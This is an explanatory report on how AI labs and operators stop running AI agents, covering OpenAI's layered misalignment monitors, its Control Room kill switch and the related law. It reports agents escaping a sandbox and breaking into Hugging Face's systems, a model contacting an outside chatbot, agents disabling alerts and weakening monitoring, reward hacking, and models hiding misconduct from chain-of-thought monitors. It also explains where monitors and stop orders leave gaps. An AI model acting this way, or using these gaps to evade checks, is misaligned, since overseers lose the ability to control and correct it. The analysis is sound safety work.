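Knight Capital had warnings before the market opened, but no rule requiring it to stop in response. OpenAI had a similar gap in June 2026, when staff investigated an alert about its agents and let the agents keep running. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for such cases and built a chain of automated checks that feeds into the rule.

The term "pause trigger" can mean a rule of this kind, which can stop a running job within minutes or hours, or a company policy under which leaders halt work when a model becomes too capable. The policy works over days or weeks and depends on test results and judgment.

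### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In August 2026, after early tests of its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

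OpenAI's leaders chose how to respond to the test results, which did not trigger any shutdown automatically. The response included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because of a security incident in July. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

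Leaders can also pause a model because of problems staff notice in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

A company can also weaken its own policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So a pause now depends partly on other companies' progress, which Anthropic can't measure by testing its own models.

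### The alerts of June and July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment (sandbox) where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report shows how long it took to get from the first alert to a stop.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to agents in a test, and on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
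| 5 July | After the agents' activity brings down an internal service, a second alert leads staff to take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks the test from running |
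| 23 July | Staff report that all jobs using the main research model's family are shut down |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version |

The alert on 27 June worked, and responders identified the test the activity came from, but nothing required them to stop a test when an alert about it proved correct. The report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

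Even after OpenAI had decided to stop the models in the last two rows, it took days to find every copy in use. In response, it started work on tools that can find and halt tests across the company by the type of job, agent or task.

The alerts came from ordinary security tools. OpenAI also had monitors that checked an agent's reasoning for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends, but it was not running them on these tests. Before July, it had used them mainly on coding agents that its staff used and on the training of its most advanced models.

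### How an alert reaches a person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four layers of automated checks that run before any human responds. The early layers use little computing power and the later ones use more.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a language model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers it computes as it produces each token. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total exceeds a threshold. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

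OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if this causes false alarms. According to *OpenAI*, Diario TI's account of the October post, the company is still assessing whether the probes can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It therefore also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic the probes did not flag.

Checking every token can raise many false alarms in a long session. Suppose a probe wrongly flags one token in a million, independently of the others. It would flag about 1% of harmless sessions of 10,000 tokens, but 63% of harmless sessions of a million tokens. In August, OpenAI described a system that began with probes on every token. By October, its most advanced training runs and staff use of its coding tool Codex skipped the probes and went straight to layer 1. False alarms may explain this change, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans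 To Stop AI Agents* attributes to the sensitivity of the probes.

Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down before acting). For training runs and Codex, it reviews them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. An agent may work for hours within one turn, so OpenAI is moving to reviews at most 30 minutes apart.

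If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent at layer 2 reconstructs the case. It can read the monitored agent's full history, check the purpose of the test, and run code in an isolated environment. The purpose matters because an agent looking for security flaws may be doing what its task requires. A security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, and a separate alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.

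For sensitive jobs, layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. These records can reveal an action that the agent's written reasoning does not mention.

#### What the layers do to false alarms

An invented example shows why OpenAI uses several layers. Suppose 10 out of a million sessions are dangerous, and each layer passes on the following shares of the sessions it checks.

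| Layer | Dangerous sessions passed on | Harmless sessions passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 95% | 5% |
| Reviewer | 90% | 2% |
| Investigator | 90% | 5% |

The probes alone would raise about 50,000 false alarms. The investigator would reduce these to about 50. Staff could handle the remaining alerts, but the system would miss two or three of the 10 dangerous sessions.

The random 5% sample would nearly double the reviewer's work and the number of false alarms. It would have only a one-in-twenty chance of including any particular case that the probes missed. It would mainly help OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss.

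These figures assume that the layers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, if one model flags a harmless session, the next may well flag it too, so more false alarms would get through.

### The 30-minute rule

An alert gets the highest priority if the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system then pages the safety, security and research teams, who can end the experiment. Under the default-stop rule described earlier, they have 30 minutes to either pause the activity or show conclusively that the alert is false.

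This rule would have required a pause on 27 June, because the responders had established that the activity was real and so could not have dismissed the alert as false. But the rule applies only to the most serious alerts, and the system might have given that one a lower priority.

For less serious misalignment during training, OpenAI is setting thresholds based on severity. Depending on the case, staff should contain the problem immediately, correct it while training continues, or correct it before the next run.

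People still have to carry out the pause, but OpenAI plans to automate it. In August, it was working on a way to end tests if the people it paged did not respond "within a short period of time". In October, Diario TI described a planned safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

These two designs differ when someone answers the page but can't decide what to do. The job would continue if any response cancelled the timer, but it would still pause if only dismissing the alert did. The second design matches the 30-minute rule better because the rule requires a pause whenever there is doubt.

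In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, the 35-second stop system mentioned earlier. Raj reports that a monitoring system can send it a stop request directly. The planned timer could do the same, so no person would have to carry out the stop.

The stated times give a rough upper limit for the whole process.

| Step | Stated time |
|---|---|
| The reviewing model checks the agent again | At most 30 minutes (planned) |
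| The most serious alerts reach staff | Usually within 15 minutes |
| Staff dismiss the alert or pause the job | 30 minutes |
| Control Room blocks further output after a stop order | At most 35 seconds |

If the agent does something dangerous just after a check and each step takes the full time, the stop comes about 76 minutes later. This assumes that the 15 minutes start when the reviewer checks the agent and that staff are available to respond.

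### The replay of the July incident

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from the July incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, which was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report had estimated that the new monitoring would have paged the team "more than a day" before the break-in.

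If the break-in began on 11 July, the new monitors would have raised the alert by 10 July at the latest, about nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Even if the process took the full 76 minutes, there would have been more than a day to spare.

The replay is good evidence that the old system's lack of coverage mattered, but much weaker evidence that the new system would catch the next incident. OpenAI built the new system after studying this incident, and may have improved its monitors with these agents' behaviour in mind. The company also ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that there is no published independent validation.

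The replay also can't show what staff would have done. On 27 June, they had an alert and a correct explanation two weeks before the break-in, far more warning than 30 hours. The benefit of the earlier alert therefore depends on whether staff follow the 30-minute rule.

It would help to know how many other alerts the monitors raised when OpenAI ran them on ordinary tests, because a monitor that flagged every session would also have caught this incident.

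### The September incident

On 20 September 2026, a model in training contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

This is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI did not know beforehand what the model would do. The alert came on a Sunday, and someone still responded almost immediately.

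However, the 18 minutes measure how quickly a person began to look at the alert, and the training run was still going then. Business Today presents this as an advantage because the team could investigate during the run. Investigators can learn more from a running system, but the model can also keep acting while they watch. If the 30-minute rule applied from the alert, staff should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the model's first contact with the internet, unless they had shown that the alert was false.

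OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the sandbox. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company decided on this wider pause, as it had on the one in August. A single alert can lead to both kinds of pause, first of one run and then of a whole class of work.

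### False alarms and working hours

Diario TI reports that OpenAI published no detection rates for its monitors in the October post. The company says it tests them on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this lead came from instructions it had optimised for Sol.

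OpenAI has also given no figures for how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were due to false alerts, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate how likely an alert is to be real, or whether an automatic stop would prevent more losses than it causes.

OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for every kind of job. Only alerts from training its most advanced models can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic reach people only during working hours, and paging is switched off for staff use of Codex.

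The July incident began in tests, and on this description an alert from tests would now have to wait for working hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is about twice the warning time in the replay. The 30-minute rule is little help if nobody sees the alert. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September all came at weekends.

The formula given earlier for checking alarms helps to explain the restriction. Waking an engineer at 3 a.m. is more disruptive than asking them to check an alert during the day, so a night alert must be more likely to be real to justify it. But a real incident does just as much harm at night. If OpenAI can't make its alerts accurate enough to wake people, a timer that pauses the job until morning may be better for the most serious alerts.

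OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study of similar monitors, in which AI models read agents' logs for signs of reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). At best, a model caught about 98% of cases, but there were three false alarms for every two real catches.

On those figures, 40% of the alarms were real, so stopping would be worthwhile if the harm it prevented was more than 1.5 times the harm done by a needless stop, which is a low threshold for a serious incident. These figures come from a brief news report, though, and can't simply be applied to escapes from a sandbox. Reward hacking is common in training, and if escapes are much rarer, a far smaller share of alarms about them will be real.

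### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute that the monitored models use to produce output. This overhead varies a lot between jobs, and it may have changed since August because the most advanced training runs now run without the low-compute probes.

The effect on OpenAI's total costs depends on what share of its inference the company monitors. If monitoring covered half of all inference, total inference compute would rise by 10%. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not disclose the share. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

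OpenAI's monitoring coverage has grown since the first version. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By October, it monitored every reinforcement learning run, test and environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra. It also monitored all staff use of Codex and most jobs with models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

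At the 20% figure, monitoring a job for 24 hours uses as much computing time as 4.8 hours of the job's own inference. A false alarm that pauses the job for half an hour wastes about a tenth of that, if inference takes up most of the job's computing time and the job can restart immediately. A company that accepts this much monitoring could therefore tolerate several short false stops a day. Long investigations and slow restarts would waste much more.

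### Keeping the signal reliable

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only if the model writes down what it is really doing. If a model receives less reward in training whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up. OpenAI observed this in earlier research.

When a training example sets off the monitors, OpenAI does not change its reward or remove it from training, because either could teach the model to hide its intentions. The same risk limits what an automatic trigger can safely do. If a monitor cut off every attempt in which the model's reasoning mentioned cheating, and unfinished attempts earned nothing, the model would have the same incentive to hide its intentions. Stopping a whole training job after a rare, serious alert should create much less of this incentive, because it doesn't single out thousands of individual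 attempts.

If the reward is left unchanged, a model can still earn it through successful misconduct. According to OpenAI's technical report, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the July incident, partly because the model was sometimes rewarded for them. OpenAI plans to reduce such behaviour by improving the rewards, separately from the monitors that raise alerts.

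The reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, advanced models such as Astra have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. Activation probes and network logs do not rely on the written reasoning, so they are worth keeping even if the reviewing model catches most cases today.

Agents can also interfere with the monitoring system. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did so during two internal coding tasks and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

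Two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, also found gaps in the version in use before 21 July. About 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They did not assess the later changes, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses. As with other missing data, an operator should not assume that unreviewed traffic is safe.

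### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web reports that the company cited a 186-page risk report. This argument sets a condition for continuing, but an automatic trigger would also need a measurable sign that the safeguards had failed and a deadline for responding.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also developed activation probes, but for another purpose. As of January 2026, Anthropic's probes screened for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes screened users' messages for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. In Google DeepMind's tests, known techniques for getting around safeguards succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested.

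These probes are designed to catch people who misuse a model. They could miss an agent that leaves its sandbox during a legitimate test, because nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. A laboratory that wants to stop such an agent needs monitors that follow its actions throughout the task, and a rule for what staff must do after an alert.

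## What a stop order shuts off and what it leaves running

Deciding to stop an AI system does not by itself make it stop. In OpenAI's September incident, a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. It didn't, staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone eventually ended it by hand.

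Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November 2026, could not have determined whether staff should stop the September run. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not established that it alone would have prevented the earlier incidents. But once a person or a monitor has decided to stop a job, a single order should now be enough.

### How Control Room stops a job

Control Room governs access to inference, the step in which a model produces output. Raj and Diario TI describe the sequence.

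1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a test. The job's code registers with Control Room and receives a unique identifier. If the job involves an agent, it also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and only then produces output.
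4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier, and Control Room records the job as terminated.
5. From then on, every engine refuses requests with that identifier, whichever model the job asks for.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because many teams write the code for research jobs and change it often. A bug might keep a job running after an instruction to stop. The engine code has far fewer versions, and every job needs an engine to get output.

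The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the engines don't have to contact Control Room for every request. Suppose an engine receives 200 requests a second from one job and reuses each permission for 35 seconds. It then contacts Control Room once in that time instead of 7,000 times, but after a stop order it may keep serving the job until the permission expires. The average delay for one engine would be 17.5 seconds. If the job used ten engines whose permissions expired at unrelated times, the last engine would stop after about 32 seconds on average. An agent that uses a tool every five seconds could act about seven more times in the full 35 seconds.

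Old permissions are a much bigger problem in systems that check them only once, when an agent starts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that attackers can exploit these outdated permissions.

#### What keeps running

CIOL points out that the research process may keep running after a stop order, without further model output. This is harmless if the process is only waiting for a reply. But if the agent has already started a program that copies files to another server, that program can finish without the model. In September, the agent contacted an outside chatbot, whose replies do not pass through Control Room. A program that sent such messages by itself could keep sending them after the stop order.

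The order also applies to only one job identifier, so if agents in that job have passed instructions to agents in another, the second job continues until someone stops it too. The system doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services. OpenAI says it already has ways to take those models offline.

Control Room also can't stop a model that runs on an engine without the check. OpenAI says it searches continuously for such engines, using ordinary programs and AI agents. It has published no independent security assessment showing that it has closed every way around the system, and no independent tests of the 35-second limit under different conditions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop an AI system designed to evade them.

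### When the stop system itself fails

A system is fail-closed if it blocks activity when its own safety control breaks down, and fail-open if it lets the activity continue. Control Room is fail-closed, so if the engines can't reach it, they refuse all requests until it is working again. When OpenAI announced the system, this fail-closed behavior already applied to research on its most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to other research within days.

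#### A research training run

Suppose a laboratory's stop service fails for 20 minutes during a training run on 2,000 processors that cost $3 an hour each. If the system is fail-closed, the run pauses and the laboratory loses about $2,000 of computing time. If it is fail-open, the run continues, but nobody can stop it through the service.

The rule for acting on alarms, p > C/(C + H), applies here too. If the pause would avert $100 million of harm when the agents are misbehaving, it is worthwhile as long as the chance that they are misbehaving is above about 1 in 50,000. An ordinary software fault gives no reason to think they are, so the chance may well be lower than that.

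The case for failing closed depends on deliberate outages. An intruder, or an agent that has learned to avoid interruption, could disable a fail-open stop service and then act freely. If even one outage in 10,000 were deliberate and led to the $100 million loss, the pause would be worth its cost. Failing closed also removes much of the incentive to disable the service, because doing so would stop the agent.

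Frequent short outages could still make a fail-closed system disruptive. Caching permissions can help, because engines with a valid permission could keep running through a ten-second fault. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35-second delay to zero. If it does so by checking every request, even a momentary fault in Control Room could interrupt research.

#### A hospital triage model

Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank emergency patients by urgency, and a second program that checks the rankings for errors crashes. If the system is fail-closed, the rankings disappear, and a patient with a heart attack may wait behind one with a sprained ankle. If it is fail-open, the rankings keep appearing and are probably as good as they were a minute earlier, but nobody will know if they go wrong.

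Neither is a good choice for long, so the hospital needs a safe state, as the bank does for its fraud model. In the hospital's safe state, nurses rank patients by a written procedure, which takes more staff. Suppose 20 patients arrive each hour, and a nurse needs two minutes per patient with the model's help but five without it. One nurse can assess everyone while the model is working but only 12 patients an hour when it is off, so the queue grows by eight each hour. Two nurses could assess 24 an hour without the model, which is enough to keep up with arrivals.

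The safe state therefore exists only if the hospital can find a second nurse. If that takes ten minutes, the system could keep showing the rankings until then, with a clear warning that nothing is checking them, and then remove them. But if the checking program is working and finds that the rankings are wrong, the hospital should remove them at once, even if one nurse has to manage alone for a while.

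The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default, and that they keep some functions working when others fail. The hospital would have to plan for both, since referring cases to people helps only if those people have time to deal with them.

### How much to stop

A company that uses AI agents can stop them at four levels. Stopping a request blocks one action, such as a payment. Stopping a session ends one task or conversation. Stopping an agent ends all its sessions, and stopping the account shuts off everything the company runs with that AI provider.

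Suppose a company has eight agents with 50 sessions each, and a monitor flags one session. Each session stopped needlessly wastes $20 of work, and a real problem would cost $10,000.

| What the company stops | Cost of a needless stop | Stop if the alarm is at least this likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| The session | $20 | 0.2% |
| The agent | $1,000 | 9% |
| The whole account | $8,000 | 44% |

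The company should therefore stop the session on fairly weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to stop everything, unless the cause could affect other sessions. If the problem is a planted instruction in a document that all eight agents read, the possible harm is far greater than $10,000, and the last two percentages fall.

A session can also include agents the company doesn't know about. Some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators can't always see them. It recommends keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent that isn't on it. If the register also records which agent created each sub-agent, an order to stop a session can include all of its sub-agents.

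A laboratory may need to stop a whole class of jobs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused inference on its research clusters for all runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The pause covered more than the jobs known to be involved but did not stop all research.

### How to carry out the stop

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, pending formal guidance. It says an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC adds that the operator may have to restrict network access and cut the agent's connection to the model as well as stop the AI process. Each of these three steps leaves something running.

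| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | The program that sends requests to the model | Sub-agents and programs on other machines |
| Cut the connection to the model | New decisions by the agent | Programs the agent has already started |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | New logins to the company's systems | Sessions that are already open, and anything that needs no login |
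| Cut the network | Contact with other machines | Work on the same machine, including deleting files |

An operator who suspects an attack should use several stop methods together. Ending the agent's process may not keep it stopped, because many companies run software that automatically restarts any program that stops. The operator has to turn that software off first. The agent must not be able to change any of the stop methods, because it may disable them by mistake, to finish its task, or on an attacker's instructions.

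Revoking credentials works well only if the company has prepared for it. If an agent uses an employee's account, the company can't lock out the agent without locking out the employee. The NCSC therefore recommends giving every agent its own identity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists an agent's credentials: API keys, which identify a program to an online service; OAuth grants, which let it act on a user's behalf; SSH keys, which open remote machines; and sessions already logged in. An agent can still have access through an open session after the operator cancels its API keys.

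Short-lived credentials limit the damage from such an oversight. If the agent can't renew them, a forgotten one stops working when it expires, for example after 15 minutes. The company can also keep the credentials in a proxy, a separate program that adds them to the agent's requests. The agent never holds them, and the company can cut off its access by closing the proxy.

Somebody must also have the authority to give the order. In May 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security company that builds its own agents, says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting".

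The software may restrict who can cancel a job. For example, according to *Cancel AI job*, a documentation page from the software vendor Omni, only the job's owner or an administrator can cancel it. If neither is on duty at night, the job continues until morning. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours and extending them to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

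The first warning about an agent may come from outside the company that operates it. The NCSC advises operators to make it easy for other organisations to tell whose agent is contacting them. An organisation that notices strange requests from an agent can't report them to the operator if it doesn't know who the operator is.

### ServiceNow's automatic stop

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes an automatic stop for a common and expensive fault. ServiceNow sells software that businesses use to manage tasks. A change to a record in that software, such as a customer's complaint, can trigger an AI agent. If someone sets up the trigger badly, the agent may run repeatedly on the same record, and the business pays for every run.

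Once a day, ServiceNow counts how often each trigger has fired. By default, a day is abnormal if the trigger fired at least five times on each of at least 25 records. On the first abnormal day, ServiceNow emails a warning to the creators of the trigger and of the agent, and on the second it sends a stronger one. On the third abnormal day in a row, it can switch the trigger off. By then the agent has run at least 375 times (5 × 25 × 3).

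By default, however, the system only sends warnings, and customers have to select "enforce" mode if they want it to switch triggers off. ServiceNow's documentation lists the same emails for both modes, and the third email's subject line describes the trigger as "inactive". If customers in warning-only mode receive that subject line, they may think the fault is over while the agent keeps running.

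Even in enforce mode, some expensive faults never count as abnormal. A trigger that fires 100 times a day on each of 24 records causes 2,400 runs a day, but a fault must affect at least 25 records to count. A trigger that fires four times on each of 10,000 records causes 40,000 runs, but four firings per record is below the limit. Customers can change all these thresholds, and adding a limit on total runs would catch both cases.

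The system writes a record of each run before the run begins, but ServiceNow states that this never interrupts the user's conversation. If the system can't write the record, the agent presumably runs anyway and the run isn't counted, which makes the count fail-open. This is reasonable for a feature that mainly prevents unnecessary charges, but failing open or waiting three days would be a poor choice for an agent that can delete data or move money.

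Switching a trigger back on resets the count to the first day. If the owner has not fixed the fault, the agent can run for another three days before the system switches the trigger off again.

### A payment agent stopped halfway

Suppose an agent has to send five payments to a company's suppliers. Just after it sends the third, a monitor triggers a stop order, and the operator ends the agent's process, revokes its credentials and cuts its network connection.

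| Payment | State after the stop | What staff need to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $4,000 | The supplier has the money | If the payment was wrong, ask for a refund |
| 2: $2,500 | The bank will carry it out tonight | If it is wrong, cancel it before then |
| 3: $6,000 | The agent sent it, but lost its connection before the bank replied | Ask the bank whether it arrived |
| 4: $1,500 | It is waiting in the company's payment queue | Hold it, or another program may send it |
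| 5: $3,000 | The agent has not created it | Add it to the list of unpaid bills |

The stop order doesn't reverse any of this. The second payment will still go out tonight unless someone cancels it. The agent's credentials no longer work, so that person needs separate access to the bank.

If the first payment was wrong, it needs a compensating transaction, which is a new transaction that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund of $4,000. Unlike undoing the payment, a refund requires the supplier's cooperation, may incur a bank fee, and leaves both transactions in the accounts. If the supplier is a fraudster, there will be no refund. The operator should therefore put the strictest checks before actions that have no reliable compensating transaction.

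The third payment is the most awkward because nobody at the company knows whether it went through. The supplier may get $12,000 if staff send it again, or nothing if they don't. Staff could safely resend it if every payment had a unique reference and the bank paid only once per reference. Engineers call a request idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as when Omni's cancel command is sent twice for the same job.

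#### Stopping at once or at the next checkpoint

Many systems do not interrupt work already under way. According to *Cancel a job*, documentation from the software vendor Galtea, a cancelled job that is still waiting never runs. A job that has started detects the cancellation signal at its next checkpoint and then starts nothing new, but the system does not reverse work already in progress. At Omni, a running job finishes its current round of work, and a job that is already delivering its results can't be cancelled.

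With this kind of stop, the payment agent would wait for the bank's reply to the third payment and record it, so staff would know whether the payment had gone through. The operator could also keep the agent from stopping between two linked steps by placing the checkpoint after both. For example, if the fourth payment had been a transfer to cover the third, an immediate stop could leave the account overdrawn.

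The disadvantage is that a hijacked agent also gets to finish what it is doing. An operator can use checkpoints for faults that only waste money, such as ServiceNow's repeated runs, and stop the agent immediately when it may be working for an attacker. Cleaning up after an interrupted payment probably costs less than letting a fraudulent one go through.

### Before the agent restarts

Restarting the payment agent with the same list would make it send the first three payments again, at an extra cost of up to $12,500. If it skipped every payment that has a bank reply in its log, it would still repeat the third, which has none. Staff therefore need to compare the list with the bank's records as well as the agent's log. They should also check whether anyone has paid a bill by hand in the meantime.

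The log is useful only if the agent could not have changed it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to give agents no write access to logs and to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

Staff then need to find out why the monitor triggered the stop. If it was a false alarm, they can restart the agent once the payments are in order. If an invoice contained a planted instruction, they have to remove the instruction from the agent's stored memory as well as from the inbox, or the agent may follow it again. They should also issue new credentials instead of reactivating the old ones, which an attacker may have copied.

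A restart doesn't have to restore everything at once. After its pause in the summer, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way for research jobs to run code. Similarly, the payment agent could spend its first week after a restart preparing payments for a person to send.

The company must also decide who can approve the restart. In OpenAI's system for long-running sessions, the user can let the model continue if the monitor was wrong. This is convenient for frequent, minor alarms, but a user who wants the task finished may be too quick to call an alarm false. For an agent that moves money, someone who isn't waiting for the payments should approve the restart.

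Before that person approves it, the company can test the stop with a copy of the agent and a dummy bank account. It should give the stop order partway through a list of payments and measure how long payments keep reaching the dummy account. If they are still arriving ten minutes later, the stop order probably isn't reaching an open session, a sub-agent or a queue.

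## What laws and standards require

Operators choose most of the settings described so far, but some laws and standards restrict their choices. The main rules on retraining permit automatic updates if the operator has planned them in advance. An Australian government standard recommends automatic rollback after certain failures. The rules on shutdown mostly require that a person or a public authority be able to stop a system. In the US, most of these rules are still bills or recommendations.

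### Retraining medical devices in the United States

In the US, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device usually needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the changed version. If this applied to every retraining, hospitals could wait months for each update. Congress therefore changed the law in 2022 to allow predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), expects these plans to be particularly useful for AI devices that change over time.

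The FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the Federal Register (2024) notice of an earlier version, a plan should describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and their expected effects. These can include changes the software makes automatically. The law, now in force, therefore permits automatic retraining, but no manufacturer has to use it.

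Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays of adults and moves urgent cases to the top of the radiologist's list. The software finds 91% of collapsed lungs. The company expects hospitals to buy new makes of X-ray machine, so its plan covers retraining on images from those machines. Retraining starts when the company has 5,000 labelled images from a new make. To pass the test that follows, on X-rays of 400 adults with collapsed lungs, the new model must have a detection rate whose 95% confidence interval has a lower end of at least 90%.

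#### A change inside the plan

A hospital group buys a new make of machine, and the company retrains the model on its images. The new model finds 372 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 93%. The lower end of the interval is

0.93 − 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400) ≈ 0.905,

so the model passes. The company can install it without a new application, and its pipeline could do so automatically if the plan allows that.

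If the model had found 368 of the 400 (92%), the lower end would have been 89.3% and the company would have had to keep the old model, even though the new one appeared slightly better. In a test on 800 patients, the same 92% result would have passed, because the lower end would have been 90.1%. But the company has to fix the size of the test in the plan. If it could keep adding patients until the model passed, it would sooner or later get a lucky result, as with repeated checks during a canary release.

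#### A change outside the plan

The company then uses the same pipeline to retrain the model to find collapsed lungs in children. The new model finds 96% of them. The company still needs a new application, regardless of the model's accuracy, because its plan covers only adults and the change would give the device a new group of patients.

The plan is in effect a promotion gate with legal force. It works best for changes the manufacturer can foresee. If the model starts to fail for an unforeseen reason, the repair may fall outside the plan, in which case an automatic pipeline must not install it.

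### Retraining under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, a category that covers certain sensitive uses and some AI in regulated products. Models that score individual borrowers or rank emergency patients are high-risk. The category excludes models that detect financial fraud, so it would include the bank's lending model but not its fraud model.

The provider of a high-risk system must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

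For example, the bank could document that it will retrain its lending model every month on the same kinds of input, with fixed limits on the error rate for each group of borrowers. Those retrainings would then need no new assessment. If the bank began to use applicants' shopping habits as an input, the exception would not apply, and the bank would need a new assessment if the change affected the model's compliance or altered its purpose.

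A lawyer might argue that a model does not "continue to learn" if it stays frozen until the bank replaces it each month. This probably makes little difference, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned in its initial assessment.

The EU exception requires less outside review than the American one. The FDA has to authorize a manufacturer's plan, whereas the provider of a lending model in the EU does its own conformity assessment. A bank could therefore write a vague plan and approve it itself. Regulators might object later, but the bank could have retrained the model many times by then.

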